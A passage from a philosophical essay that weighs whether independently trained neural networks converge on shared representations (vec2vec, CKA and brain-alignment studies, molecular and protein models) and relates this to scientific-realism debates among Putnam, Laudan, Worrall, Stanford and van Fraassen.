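The evidence is stronger for models that learn from the same kind of data. A text-embedding model turns a passage into a single vector, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a program that translates one such model's vectors into another's without being given the same passage encoded by both.

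Two sets of points with no known pairs can be matched using only the distances within each set. Suppose we remove the labels from models A and B. In both kernels, exactly one item has a similarity of 24 to one of the others and 7 to the remaining one, so it must be the second dog. The item with a similarity of 24 to it is the first dog, and the last one is the truck.

Vec2vec learns its translation from two separate sets of a million passages. One network translates vectors while another learns to distinguish the translated vectors from genuine ones. The translator must also preserve similarities between passages and recover the original vector when it translates to the other model and back. To test it, Jha and colleagues translated a passage's vector and looked for the closest of 8,192 genuine vectors in the other model. Between models built on different underlying networks, the closest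 vector belonged to the same passage 82–100% of the time.

Some of the other perfect scores mean little because three of the models were built on the same network, BERT, and their vectors already matched 99–100% of the time without translation. The results were also weaker on text unlike the training material. Translations between models built on different networks usually still worked well on tweets, but on medical records they found the right vector only 1–60% of the time. With CLIP, a model trained on both text and images, the figure ranged from 0 to 72%. Because training was unstable, Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result.

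*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) achieved similar or better accuracy than vec2vec with a much simpler method. It groups each model's vectors into clusters, matches the clusters by comparing their tables of similarities, and then looks for a rotation that lines up the two spaces. It needs about 60,000 passages and an ordinary processor. Since a rotation leaves all distances unchanged, the method's success suggests that these text models' spaces share much more than nearest neighbours. The match is still imperfect, since vec2vec's translations between models with different underlying networks had an average cosine of 0.74 to 0.87 with the true vectors.

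Jha and colleagues call their claim the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It is stronger because it says that a translation can be learned without paired examples, but it covers only networks trained on the same type of data with the same objective. All the models had learned to place similar texts together, and they were tested only on text. The result shows that their shared structure is rich enough to identify individual passages, but not whether that structure comes from the world or from the way people write about it. It also means that someone who steals a database of vectors could recover information about the documents.

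A theorem in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives conditions under which networks trained on different types of data would learn representations that differ only by a rotation. The networks learn from pairs of inputs treated as two views of the same thing, such as two crops of one photograph. The two types of data must depict the same world, and the training pairs must connect the same states of that world. The second condition is demanding because people choose how to form the pairs, and two crops of a photograph may not be related in the same way as two neighbouring sentences.

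### What a philosopher may take as given

An argument about realism can safely assume that separately trained vision and language models agree, well beyond chance, on which things are broadly alike. This agreement holds after calibration and in larger collections, as long as "broadly alike" means something like being among the nearest 1% of items. The argument can assume considerably more agreement between models of the same type of data, including on much of the fine detail.

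It would be risky to assume that all models are converging on a single geometry, or that agreement between vision and language will keep growing. An argument can rely on good models putting dogs and trucks in different groups, but not on every good model putting exactly the same distance between a dog and a wolf.

There is also no agreed standard for how much similarity counts as a lot. Gröger and colleagues note that these scores have no true scale, so calibration can show that agreement exceeds chance but not that it is nearly complete. The most useful comparison so far is with pairs of vision models, which are still more similar to each other than vision models are to language models.

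## Whether the models are independent witnesses

Agreement between neural networks is evidence about the world only if the networks would probably have disagreed had the world been different. Two newspapers that report the same fire support each other if each sent a reporter, but not if both printed the same agency story. Wittgenstein imagined the extreme case, someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. Neural networks could likewise agree because of a more immediate cause that they share, such as the same training data.

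### Counting molecules

The best-known case in which agreement carried great weight comes from physics. Around 1900, some respected scientists still regarded molecules as a useful fiction. Jean Perrin's book *Atoms* (1913) collected estimates of Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in 18 grams of water, from more than a dozen methods. These methods drew on the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid, the viscosity of gases, the blue of the sky, radioactive decay, the light from hot bodies and other phenomena. The estimates fell between roughly 6 and 7.5 × 10²³, and the accepted value is about 6.02 × 10²³.

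The philosopher Wesley Salmon treated this in 1984 as an argument for a common cause. If there were no molecules, the experiments would have had almost nothing to do with one another, and their agreement would have been an extraordinary coincidence. Salmon built on Hans Reichenbach's principle that when *A* and *B* occur together more often than chance would explain, and neither causes the other, we should look for an earlier cause *C* such that *A* and *B* are independent once we know *C*. Wentworth and Lorell's mediation condition requires the same kind of independence.

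In Perrin's case *C* is the true number of molecules. Once we know it, the error in the measurement from the sky doesn't help us predict the error in the measurement from radioactivity. If all the methods had relied on one faulty thermometer, they could have agreed on a wrong number, and the thermometer would have been the common cause of their agreement.

At least five things could explain why neural networks learn similar representations: their architecture (the design of the network), their training objective, their training data, people's choices about what to record, and the world.

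### What one agreement is worth

Suppose two models share some grouping. On hypothesis *W* they share it because the world is divided that way, and on hypothesis *S* they share it only because of their data. Bayes' theorem tells us to multiply the odds of *W* against *S* by the likelihood ratio,

*P*(agreement | *W*) / *P*(agreement | *S*).

Suppose agreement has probability 0.9 under *W*. If both models learned from the same web pages, its probability under *S* is perhaps 0.85. The ratio is then 0.9/0.85, or about 1.06, and someone who gave *W* a 50% chance should move to 51.4%. If the models learned from unrelated data, the probability under *S* might be only 0.1. The ratio is then 9, and the same person should move to 90%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the same agreement can be much stronger evidence for *W* when the models learned from unrelated data.

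Adding more models adds little evidence if they share web text. Ten models provide nine agreements with the first model, but we may multiply the ratios for these agreements only if, under each hypothesis, one agreement doesn't make the next more likely. If that were so, nine ratios of 9 would multiply to about 390 million, and even nine ratios of 1.06 would multiply to about 1.7. But shared web text does make later agreements more likely. Once two models have picked up a grouping from the text, the other eight will very probably pick it up too, whether or not it exists in the world. The later agreements therefore have ratios close to 1, and the total stays near 1.06.

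Statisticians have a formula for the similar case of measurements with correlated errors. If *n* measurements are equally precise and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, their average is as good as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent measurements. With ρ = 0.9, ten measurements are worth about 1.1, and a hundred are still worth about 1.1. In the earlier example of beachgoers who mostly record sharks near swimmers, a hundred models trained on the records would all learn the same false association.

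Today's large models learn from much of the same text. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* that the developers of GPT, Jamba, Llama, PaLM and Phi all used parts of Common Crawl, a huge public copy of the web. GPT, Llama and PaLM also learned from Wikipedia and books.

To find out how much such sharing matters, they trained pairs of small networks and varied the proportion of training examples that the two had in common, from none to all. CKA rose with the overlap for almost all the image classifiers and language models. In another experiment, both networks saw the same pictures, each with a coloured shape and a digit, but the similarity of their tasks varied. The pairings ranged from one network sorting by shape and the other by digit to both sorting by shape, digit and colour. CKA rose as the tasks became more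 alike.

So shared data and shared tasks both cause agreement, at least in small networks. Li and colleagues report that similarity depended most strongly on overlap when data and task varied together, but they used different pictures for the task experiment, so this ranking is tentative. Even their networks with no examples in common were not independent, because each pair's examples came from the same collection, which the same people had put together.

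### Networks that have learned nothing

Untrained networks have random weights, so any similarity between their representations can't come from their objective or training data. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared untrained and trained networks using 14 language models and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average similarity (CKA) was 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones.

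CKA is biased upwards for wide representations, but overlap among the five nearest neighbours was also higher for the untrained models than for the trained ones, at 0.592 against 0.435. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the agreement between language models comes from their shared architecture, and that training makes models less similar, contrary to the Platonic hypothesis.

The first conclusion seems right, or at least we shouldn't attribute all the similarity between trained models to training. The second is too hasty. A random network still passes on differences between its inputs, and the 800 problems come from four tests with different formats. Two untrained networks may agree because both separate long problems from short ones, or one format from another. Similarly, two clerks who can't read would agree perfectly if they both sorted letters by envelope size. If they learned to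 read and sorted by subject instead, they might agree somewhat less, but we would learn more about the letters from their agreement.

The comparison may also depend on the choice of layers. Elsewhere in the paper, the middle layers of trained models have a CKA of 0.944, higher than the figure for untrained models. A better test would compare trained and untrained networks layer by layer, on problems of the same length and format.

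They also found that the models agreed more closely on problems that most of them failed, which bears on whether the agreement tracks the facts. The average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. The same pattern appeared with nearest neighbours and in two models of 70 and 72 billion weights. Mathematics was an exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. If witnesses agreed most closely where they were mistaken, we would suspect that they shared a source. Here the source may be the way the networks process a problem they can't solve. Usama and Chang found that attention, which a language model uses to select earlier words, spread more evenly over the text of hard problems, and this could blur the differences between models.

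### Comparisons with brains

A brain looks like a much better second witness, because it doesn't have the architecture of an artificial network and didn't learn from Common Crawl. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used CKA to compare 594 vision models and 36 language models with brain scans of four people looking at photographs. The scans used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. The vision models received the photographs, and the language models received human-written captions.

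Models that did better on standard tests were more similar to the brains, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. In one family of vision models, the similarity reached about 85% of its maximum after a fifth of the training, while accuracy rose more slowly. The 2025 version of *Alignment between Brains and AI* suggested that brain-like representations might be a necessary step towards good performance. The abstract of the 2026 conference version calls them only an early correlate of learning, which is all the timing can support. It also warns that the language result concerns the meaning of visual scenes, since pictures evoked all the brain activity.

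Better language models are usually bigger, so some of the correlation may come from size. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* and concluded that larger and more capable models tend to match brains better. However, they also describe a study in which Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained models of the same design and width. With this control, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. In another study, training on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, produced nearly as close a match as training on billions.

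*Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* has the most informative design because Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained the models themselves. They varied the model size, the length of training and the type of image across eight versions of DINOv3, a vision model that learns from images without labels. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts brain activity from a model's activity, and correlated its predictions with the brain activity recorded for photographs left out of the fitting.

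Training clearly adds to the similarity here. Averaged over the brain, the correlation was 0.03 before training and 0.09 after it, with a peak of 0.45 at the best location. Model size mattered less, with correlations of 0.096 for models with 21 million weights and 0.107 for those with 1.1 billion.

To test the effect of image type, Raugel and colleagues trained three copies of one network on 10 million images each: ordinary photographs from the web for the first, satellite images for the second, and fluorescence microscope images of cells for the third. All three became more like the brain during training. Since the third copy was trained only on cells, part of the match must come from something other than the content of ordinary photographs, probably from edges, textures and other simple patterns that occur in all kinds of images. But the copy trained on ordinary photographs matched the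 brain best, both in the first visual area of the cortex and in the prefrontal cortex.

This could mean that the rest of the match depends on seeing the world from a human point of view. It could also mean that the other two copies were at a disadvantage, because the test used everyday scenes unlike anything in their training. Comparing each copy with the brain also doesn't measure how similar the copies are to one another, since each may predict brain activity from different features. And all eight models belong to one family, so we can't infer from this study what would have happened with another architecture or objective.

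Even if a brain and an ordinary vision model matched perfectly, the match might reflect people's choices about what to photograph rather than the structure of the world.

### Molecules, materials and proteins

Models in chemistry learn from data that are much further from everyday human life. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, most of which represent molecules, materials or proteins. Some take the positions of atoms as input, and others take strings of characters that describe a molecule's bonds or a protein's amino acid sequence.

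Among models that predict the energy of a material, the more accurate ones had representations more similar to those of the most accurate one, UMA Medium. Edamadaka and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are learning a common representation of physical reality. But these models have a lot else in common. They all learned to predict energies, and the comparison used the last layer before the prediction, where accurate models can be expected to resemble one another. Their training sets also overlap heavily. The energies were calculated using density functional theory, an approximate quantum mechanical method, rather than measured. Of the 34 models that take atomic positions, 30 learned from energies calculated with versions of a single approximation, PBE. If PBE is wrong about a material, these models will tend to make the same error.

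One of the exceptions is MACE-OFF, which was trained on a different dataset of small molecules, with energies computed using a different approximation. It predicts the energies of small molecules well but resembles the other accurate models only weakly. Edamadaka and colleagues think it has learned a representation that works only for a narrow range of molecules, and they point out that one of the other models does better on a broader test. They may be right, but MACE-OFF is also one of the more independent models in the study, so its weak resemblance to the others is some evidence against convergence.

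On materials like those in training, two models with different architectures and the same training data were more alike than two with the same architecture and different data. On large molecules unlike anything most of the models had seen, the models grouped by architecture instead. Nearly all of them performed poorly on these molecules. Their representations still contained almost the same information, apparently because all of them left out the same things, so agreement alone would have made the models look reliable.

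The comparisons across types of input are more persuasive. Models that read strings and models that take atomic positions arranged small molecules more similarly than vision and language models arrange pictures and captions, even though the string models were not trained on calculated energies. However, a string contains nearly all the relevant structural information about these simple molecules, so this is close to the one-to-one case in which Huh and colleagues' argument works best. Chemists also designed the string notation, which already divides a molecule into atoms and bonds.

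Across types of input, protein models matched about twice as well as the best pairs for small molecules. This matters because the sequences came from evolution, and people only chose which ones to record. Some of the models learned from both sequences and structures, so their agreement is weaker evidence. The models that learned from structures alone, ESM-IF1 and ProteinMPNN, are designed to predict a protein's sequence from its shape, so they share a target with the sequence models. Still, the way a chain folds depends on physics, and it is hard to see how human habits of description could have put information about folding into the sequences.

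### Simulated worlds

The agreement among the action predictors in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* does not seem to come only from the vision models that feed them. Neighbour overlap was usually lower among the barely trained predictors than among the vision models, and then often rose over ten rounds of training. The predictors did not generally become more like their own vision models as they trained, so training must have produced some new agreement.

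The new agreement was sometimes enough to combine parts of different predictors. The researchers used a small trained adapter to join the first half of a predictor built on DINOv2 to the second half of one built on SigLIP, another vision model. The hybrid succeeded in 90% of trials in a simple maze and 62% in a harder task. But when the first half came from a predictor built on MAE, the hybrids almost always failed at the harder task. Training for up to 50 rounds did not steadily increase the agreement.

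All the predictors had the same six-layer design and the same objective, and within each task they learned from the same simulated world. Only the vision models differed. The experiment therefore shows that a common task can lead predictors to arrange different inputs in similar ways. Huh and colleagues expect this, but so does anyone who attributes convergence to shared pressures.

### The missing experiment

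Each comparison removes some of the possible common causes and leaves others.

| Comparison | Causes it removes | Causes it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained language models with each other | Objective, training data, anything learned about the world | Architecture, the wording of the test problems |
| Ordinary vision models with brains | Most of the architecture, the training method | People's choice of photographs, the world |
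| Satellite-trained model with brains | Also most of people's choice of training scenes | Cameras that people designed, everyday test photographs, the world |
| Materials models with each other | Some of the architecture | Energy objective, overlapping data, PBE, the world |
| String models with atomic models | Objective, most of the training data | Chemical notation, people's choice of molecules, the world |
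| Protein sequence models with structure models | Type of input, human authorship of the data | Prediction of amino acids, people's choice of proteins, the world |
| World models with each other | The vision model | Predictor design, objective, simulated data |

Nobody has yet ruled out human influence on the data, shared architecture and shared objectives all at once, leaving the world as the only common cause of convergence. That would take at least one capable learner trained on data that people neither made nor selected, and a second learner with a different architecture and objective, such as an ordinary model trained on the web.

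The first learner could train on data from instruments that record sound, heat or radar echoes at random times and places. People would still build the instruments, but they would not choose which moments to keep. Researchers would then show both learners the same randomly chosen scenes and compare their representations. They would need untrained copies of both networks to measure the effect of architecture. They would also need a control learner with the same architecture and objective, trained on the same recordings but with the co-occurrence of events scrambled. If the real recordings produced agreement and the scrambled ones did not, shared human data, architecture and objective would all be poor explanations for it, and the likelihood ratio would be closer to 9 than to 1.06.

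The difficulty is making the first learner capable enough. The full DINOv3 models were trained on 1.7 billion images, but the satellite and cell versions on only 10 million each. Telescopes, seismometers and weather stations already produce very large records, though people chose where to put these instruments and what they detect. If a weak learner disagreed with the web-trained model, defenders of the Platonic hypothesis could fairly reply that they had predicted convergence only among systems that are good at many tasks.

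## Whether success and agreement justify realism, as convergent realists hold

Even if someone ran that experiment and the two learners agreed, we would still need a reason to think that what successful learners agree on is true. Philosophers of science have argued about this for decades with regard to scientific theories. Huh and colleagues compare their hypothesis to one position in that debate, convergent realism.

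### The no-miracles argument

Engineers design lasers on the assumption that atoms contain electrons with particular energies, and the lasers work. If there were nothing like electrons, their working would be an astonishing stroke of luck. In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". His argument is an inference to the best explanation, in which we accept a hypothesis because it would explain the facts better than its rivals.

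Convergence gives the realist a second fact to explain. In *Realism and Reason*, Putnam (1977) points out that earlier theories are very often limiting cases of later ones, meaning that the later theory gives nearly the same answers wherever the earlier one worked. For an aircraft flying at 300 metres per second, Einstein's formula for momentum differs from Newton's by about one part in two trillion. We would expect this if both theories describe the same masses and motions.

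Boyd (1983), in *On the Current Status of the Issue of Scientific Realism*, lists four claims that scientific realists typically make:

- Theoretical terms such as "electron" are meant to refer to things.
- Ordinary scientific evidence often confirms that theories are approximately true.
- Mature sciences progress largely by getting closer to the truth, and later theories build on earlier ones.
- The reality that theories describe is largely independent of what anyone thinks.

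Boyd is a realist, but he finds the no-miracles argument incomplete. An empiricist can reply that for any theory about unobservable things, one can construct others that contradict it about those things but make the same observable predictions, so no experiment can favour one of them. The no-miracles argument suggests that this reasoning is wrong but doesn't explain why. Boyd defends realism by pointing to scientific method. Scientists rely on existing theories to decide which instruments to trust and which hypotheses to test, and he argues that these decisions would not keep succeeding if the theories were badly wrong.

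Putnam's *Three Kinds of Scientific Realism* (1982) distinguishes realism as convergence from materialism and from metaphysical realism. By then he had rejected metaphysical realism, the view that one fixed relation holds between the words of every correct theory and the pieces of the world. In *Realism and Reason* he imagines a world that is just a straight line. One account includes points, while another includes only segments with some length and treats "point" as shorthand for a series of shrinking segments. The accounts differ on which objects exist but describe everything that happens on the line equally well. Putnam concludes that what counts as an object depends on the theory. He keeps what he calls internal realism, a scientific account of how people represent their surroundings and why this helps them reach their goals. Putnam gave the no-miracles argument its best-known form, but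 he would not have inferred from convergence that the world has one correct description.

### Ether, caloric and phlogiston

Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, argues that the history of science contradicts the realist's explanation of success. He describes realists as holding that mature theories are approximately true, that their terms refer, that later theories preserve what earlier theories got right and explain why those theories worked, and that these claims best explain why science succeeds. He then looks for successful theories whose terms did not refer to anything.

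Scientists once explained observations using phlogiston, caloric and the optical ether, but we now think that none of these exists. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. Caloric, a supposed fluid that carried heat, explained conduction, radiation and the behaviour of thermometers. The optical ether was supposed to be the medium in which light waves travel. Fresnel's version of the ether theory implied that a round disc's shadow should have a bright spot in its centre, and experimenters found one. James Clerk Maxwell thought the ether better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy.

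Laudan also gives examples of the opposite, theories that referred to real things and failed for a long time.

| Theory | Did its central terms refer? | Did it succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Optical ether, 1830s and 1840s | No | Yes |
| Caloric | No | Yes |
| Chemical atomism, 18th century | Yes | No, and most chemists gave it up |
| Prout's theory that heavy atoms consist of hydrogen | Yes | Not for most of the 19th century |
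| Wegener's theory of moving continents | Yes | Not for about thirty years |
| Geology with fixed continents, 1920–1960 | Yes | Yes, though it was wrong about basic mechanisms |

Some items on his longer list are weak, such as the humoral theory of ancient medicine, which predicted very little. The ether theory is the strongest case because its success included a surprising prediction, the kind of success that seems to call for a realist explanation.

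A realist might say that a theory only needs to be approximately true. Laudan replies that nobody has defined approximate truth in a way that makes success follow from it. Under one proposed definition, a theory is approximately true if far more of its consequences are true than false. But suppose that 900 of a theory's 1,000 consequences are true, and scientists have tested only 50, all of them false. The theory would be approximately true under this definition even though it had failed every test.

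He also disputes that later theories preserve earlier ones. Some laws of classical mechanics are limiting cases of relativity, but claims about the density of the ether can't be limiting cases, because relativity has no ether.

Finally, Laudan accuses realists of begging the question. Their critics doubt that a theory's successes show it to be true, since false theories can have true consequences. Realists answer that realism must be true because it explains the success of science, which is the same kind of inference again. He adds that realism was devised to explain that success and has made no new predictions of its own. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis does better here, since Huh and colleagues predicted translation with few or no paired examples before vec2vec achieved it, though only between text models. (The modest reading of the hypothesis predicts the same result.)

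Laudan guesses that for every successful theory that refers, there have been half a dozen successful theories that do not. This could happen even if false theories rarely succeed. Suppose scientists consider 1,000 theories, of which 10 are approximately true and all succeed. If only 5% of the other 990 succeed, that adds about 50 successful theories, so only about one successful theory in six is approximately true. The no-miracles argument therefore also depends on how common true theories are among the candidates. Boyd could say that good background theories raise this proportion by ruling out bad candidates early, but a sceptic will ask how we know that the background theories are good.

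### What survived of the ether

Realists have tried to show that successful theories got something right even when they were wrong about what exists. *In Defense of Convergent Realism* (Hardin and Rosenberg, 1982) offers two ways to do this. One is to allow that a theory can be approximately true even if its terms don't refer to anything. For example, nothing quite fits Mendel's description of a gene, but his theory of inheritance was close to the truth. The other is to say that an old term refers to whatever we now think plays the same causal role. On this view, physicists who wrote about the ether were referring to the electromagnetic field.

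Laudan (1984), in *Realism without the Real*, argues that both replies give up what realists wanted. If a successful theory can be wrong about the basic things in its domain, the success of modern genetics doesn't show that it is right about genes, so we can't use modern genetics to judge Mendel's theory. The second reply also makes it too easy for a term to refer to something real. Aristotle explained falling by each body's natural place, and Descartes explained it by whirling matter. Both were trying to explain what Newton explained by gravity, but it would be odd to say that they were referring to gravity. Laudan thinks Hardin and Rosenberg confuse trying to solve the same problems with agreeing about what exists.

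In the 1990s, Stathis Psillos proposed crediting a theory's success only to the parts that produced it. One of his cases is the speed of sound. Newton's method gives about 280 metres per second in air at 0 °C, but the real figure is about 331. Laplace, who believed heat was a fluid called caloric, realised that sound compresses air too quickly for the heat to escape, which makes the air stiffer. Accounting for this corrects the figure, whether or not heat is a fluid. The success therefore counts in favour of the claim about rapid compression, which modern physics retains, and not in favour of caloric.

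Stanford (2003), a philosopher of science, calls such replies Pyrrhic victories. His main objection to Psillos's strategy is that we use present theories to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts produced its success, so the two lists match almost automatically. Someone who wants to know which parts of today's theories to believe needs to identify the parts responsible for their success before later theories replace them. Vickers (2013) considers a method for doing this for at least some parts of a theory.

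John Worrall's structural realism (1989) says in general terms what to expect to survive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, he wanted to do justice to both the no-miracles argument and the argument from abandoned theories. His example is the passage from Fresnel's ether to Maxwell's electromagnetic field. Fresnel worked out how much light a surface reflects. If light arrives at an angle *i* from the perpendicular and continues inside the glass at an angle *r*, then for one direction of vibration the reflected wave's amplitude, as a fraction of the incoming wave's, is

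sin(*i* − *r*) / sin(*i* + *r*),

ignoring its sign. For light striking ordinary glass at 30°, *r* is about 19.5° and the ratio is 0.24, so the glass reflects about 5.8% of the energy. Fresnel thought the amplitude was a movement of the ether. In Maxwell's theory it is the strength of an electric field. The equation stayed the same, and so did the 5.8%.

Worrall concludes that Fresnel was right about the relations between quantities and wrong about what the quantities were. The obvious worry is that scientists may keep equations because they are convenient. Stemeroff (2022) argues that retained structure has to mark some sense in which the old and new theories accurately represent the same reality. Otherwise, in a phrase he takes from Psillos, its retention could be just "a pragmatic feature of scientific practice". Psillos also argues that an equation predicts nothing until someone interprets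 its symbols, so the structure can't earn all the credit. (The mathematician Max Newman raised another problem, that knowledge of bare structure may amount to almost nothing.)

Saatsi (2005) examines the same change of theory and defends realism about properties that produce a theory's success and can belong to different underlying things. For example, a wave that vibrates at right angles to its direction of travel might be in an elastic solid or in a field. This kind of realism seems to fit neural networks better than realism about equations alone, because quite different sets of weights can do the same job.

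### Success without truth

Bas van Fraassen, in *The Scientific Image* (1980), denies that success needs a realist explanation. Mice run from cats because those that didn't run died out, so we don't have to suppose that a mouse correctly perceives the cat as its enemy. Similarly, scientists discard theories that fail, so it is no surprise that the ones we still have are successful.

His alternative to realism, constructive empiricism, holds that science aims for theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that what they imply about observable things is true. A physicist can accept the theory of electrons in this sense and use it while suspending judgement about whether electrons exist.

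The usual objection is that selection explains why the theories we keep are successful, but not why any particular theory succeeds. If a choir admits only people who can sing a high C, that explains why every member can sing one, but not what about a particular member's voice makes it possible. Selection also doesn't explain why a theory chosen for its past successes should go on to succeed in new cases. An empiricist can answer that nature is regular and the theory has captured the regularity. That is an explanation of sorts, but the realist will want to know what produces the regularity.

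In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Stanford bases his argument from unconceived alternatives on the record of theorists rather than of their theories. He argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that fitted their evidence and that later scientists accepted. Darwin, for example, supposed that every part of a parent's body sends particles to the reproductive organs. He did not consider that parent and child might resemble each other because both developed from the same hereditary material. Inference to the best explanation can only choose among explanations that someone has thought of. If the true one is usually not among them, the fact that a theory is the best available explanation gives little reason to believe it.

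### Networks in place of theories

These arguments all concern theories that people wrote down and others later revised or replaced. Neural networks differ from such theories in some ways that help the realist's case and others that hurt it.

Putnam wanted to explain convergence between successive theories, such as what survived when Einstein's mechanics replaced Newton's. Most comparisons between networks use models from roughly the same period, so their agreement is more like that of chemists around 1770, most of whom accepted phlogiston. A closer analogue would be to test whether today's best models still share the groupings that capable models shared several years ago. Koepke and colleagues looked at newer language models, but they measured how well these matched a fixed vision model, not which older groupings survived.

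Agreement between successive networks could eventually be better evidence than agreement between successive scientific theories. Einstein knew Newton's theory and would have worried if his own had contradicted it at everyday speeds. If successive generations of networks, each starting from random weights, kept arriving at the same groupings, the reason could not be a deliberate effort to preserve old results. This would not apply to models trained on an older model's outputs, and the shared data discussed in the last section would still be a problem.

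Van Fraassen's explanation fits networks better than it fits science. Training adjusts weights to reduce errors, and developers then keep the designs that score well on largely the same benchmarks. Training and selection are enough to explain why the surviving models do well on those benchmarks, without appeal to a metaphysical theory.

But selection alone doesn't explain why the surviving models agree. If 100 models arrange their inputs in ten different ways, and all ten are good enough to pass, ten arrangements will remain after selection. The survivors will be alike only if few arrangements pass, and Huh and colleagues argue that few will when models must perform many tasks. The realist then has to show that the world, rather than the choice of benchmarks, narrowed the options. Laudan's objection to Hardin and Rosenberg applies here, since models trained and tested on the same tasks have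 the same problems to solve but don't necessarily have the same account of the world.

Success on new examples does not settle this either. A model trained on half of the beachgoers' shark records would do very well on the other half, and would still be wrong about sharks at the beach. Developers usually test a network on examples held back from the collection it was trained on, so success may only show that the model has learned the collection. Success on data gathered in a completely different way would be better evidence, and closer to the success of Fresnel's theory in predicting the bright spot in the shadow.

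Laudan's history also depends on theories making claims. We can say that "phlogiston" refers to nothing because chemists explained what phlogiston was supposed to be. A layer of a network contains no words and asserts nothing, so there is no obvious way to ask whether its terms refer. (A language model's sentences do contain words that refer, but they are outputs, and the convergence results are about the layers that produce them.)

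The philosopher Nicholas Shea's view of content, which Landau and Keren discuss, might supply the missing reference. Shea holds that an internal state can acquire content through learning, once feedback has given it a stable role in the system's successful behaviour. A state could then stand for dogs because training settled it into a role that depends on dogs, and it would misrepresent when a horse in bad light triggered it. On this view, it would make sense to ask what a network's states refer to, but researchers would have to answer by tracing how later layers use those states. A kernel doesn't contain that information, so measurements of kernels can't support the realist's claim that successful models refer.

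Realists and empiricists also both accept much of what models agree about. Van Fraassen, an empiricist, believes in dogs and trucks because people can see them. We therefore don't need a no-miracles argument to conclude that dogs exist when vision and language models both separate them from trucks. The argument would matter for models of molecules or proteins, whose internal states might track things nobody can observe, or for groupings that people had not noticed. But the evidence for convergence in these cases comes from fewer studies, and the models of materials mostly learned from energies that people had calculated with existing theories.

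Finally, capable models could all converge on a scheme that later models do not use. Nineteenth-century physicists had good reason to believe in the ether, since every other wave they knew needed a medium, but they agreed because none of them had a serious alternative. Today's leading models come from a small part of the range of possible learners, and there may be good schemes that none of them would reach by training on human records. Adding another model of the same sort does little to address this problem. Stanford's argument is easier to test on networks than on scientists, because researchers can build learners with unusual designs, objectives and sensory inputs and see which schemes they find.

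### Which realism fits

Structural realism fits the evidence best, because the measurements concern relations among inputs, not what the internal states stand for. Two networks can share these relations even if their neurons, widths and inputs are very different. For example, text models and counts of neighbouring pixels produce similar relations among colours. In the same way, Fresnel and Maxwell shared an equation for light but disagreed about what was vibrating.

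It has to be a weak structural realism, though. Fresnel's equation survived exactly, whereas vision and language models agree mainly on which things are broadly alike and much less on how far apart they are. A model's success also doesn't justify belief in its whole kernel, because stretching an axis can change the kernel without changing any output. Success depends on predictive structure, the regularities a model must capture to predict its data. Realism about that structure is the claim that those regularities hold in the world, not just in the records people made of it.

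Boyd and the earlier Putnam would want more than this. Boyd could point out that developers routinely reuse a trained network's representations for tasks it was not trained on, and that this would hardly keep working if the representations were badly wrong. This is a good argument against the view that models only memorise, but many of the new tasks use the same kinds of photographs and text as the training data, so the representations may be reliable only for those.

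Psillos would object that structure alone produces no success, because a network also needs later layers that use it. He would look for the parts of a representation that are responsible for its success. This strategy should work better for networks than for old theories, because researchers can delete a feature and see whether performance falls, without waiting for a better network to learn which features were right. That largely avoids Stanford's complaint about hindsight. The test would identify the features a model needs for its tasks, though these may still be artefacts of those tasks. Hardin and Rosenberg could add that the features responsible for two models' success refer to the same thing if they play the same role, but they would need to describe that role without simply naming a shared benchmark.

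Stanford would advise suspending judgement until we know whether learners very unlike today's form the same representations. That is reasonable for any claim about the one correct set of concepts, but excessive for coarse claims, such as that dogs differ from trucks, which people can check for themselves.

Van Fraassen's answer is the hardest to dismiss. He could accept that models share predictive structure and say that it is the structure of observable things, which empiricists already believe in. Structural realists and constructive empiricists can therefore hold almost the same beliefs about colours, animals and furniture. They disagree about proteins and materials, where a structural realist would expect the shared relations to hold among things nobody can see. The agreement among protein models provides some support for this, but an empiricist could still treat the models as reliable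 instruments for predicting laboratory measurements.

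## Whether shared predictive structure fixes concepts or natural kinds

Structural realists and constructive empiricists can both accept that capable models share predictive structure, but this doesn't imply that the models share concepts. One jeweller might test metal with acid and another might weigh it in water. They could agree on every piece they ever saw while attending to different properties. Even if they shared a concept of gold, we could still ask whether it marks a division in nature, because a model trained on human records can learn "weed", which groups plants by human interests, as easily as "gold".

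### The neighbours of a gold ring

Many networks that choose from a list of outputs, including language models choosing the next word, end with the same simple step. The network turns the input *x* into a vector *f(x)* and has another vector, *g(y)*, for each possible output *y*. The dot product of the two is the output's score, and the scores determine the probabilities:

*p(y | x)* = exp(*f(x)* · *g(y)*) / Σ exp(*f(x)* · *g(y′)*),

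where the sum runs over all possible outputs *y′*. Now multiply every *f(x)* by an invertible matrix *A*, and every *g(y)* by the inverse transpose of *A*. The matrices cancel:

*f(x)*ᵀ *A*ᵀ (*A*ᵀ)⁻¹ *g(y)* = *f(x)* · *g(y)*.

All the scores stay the same, and so do all the predictions.

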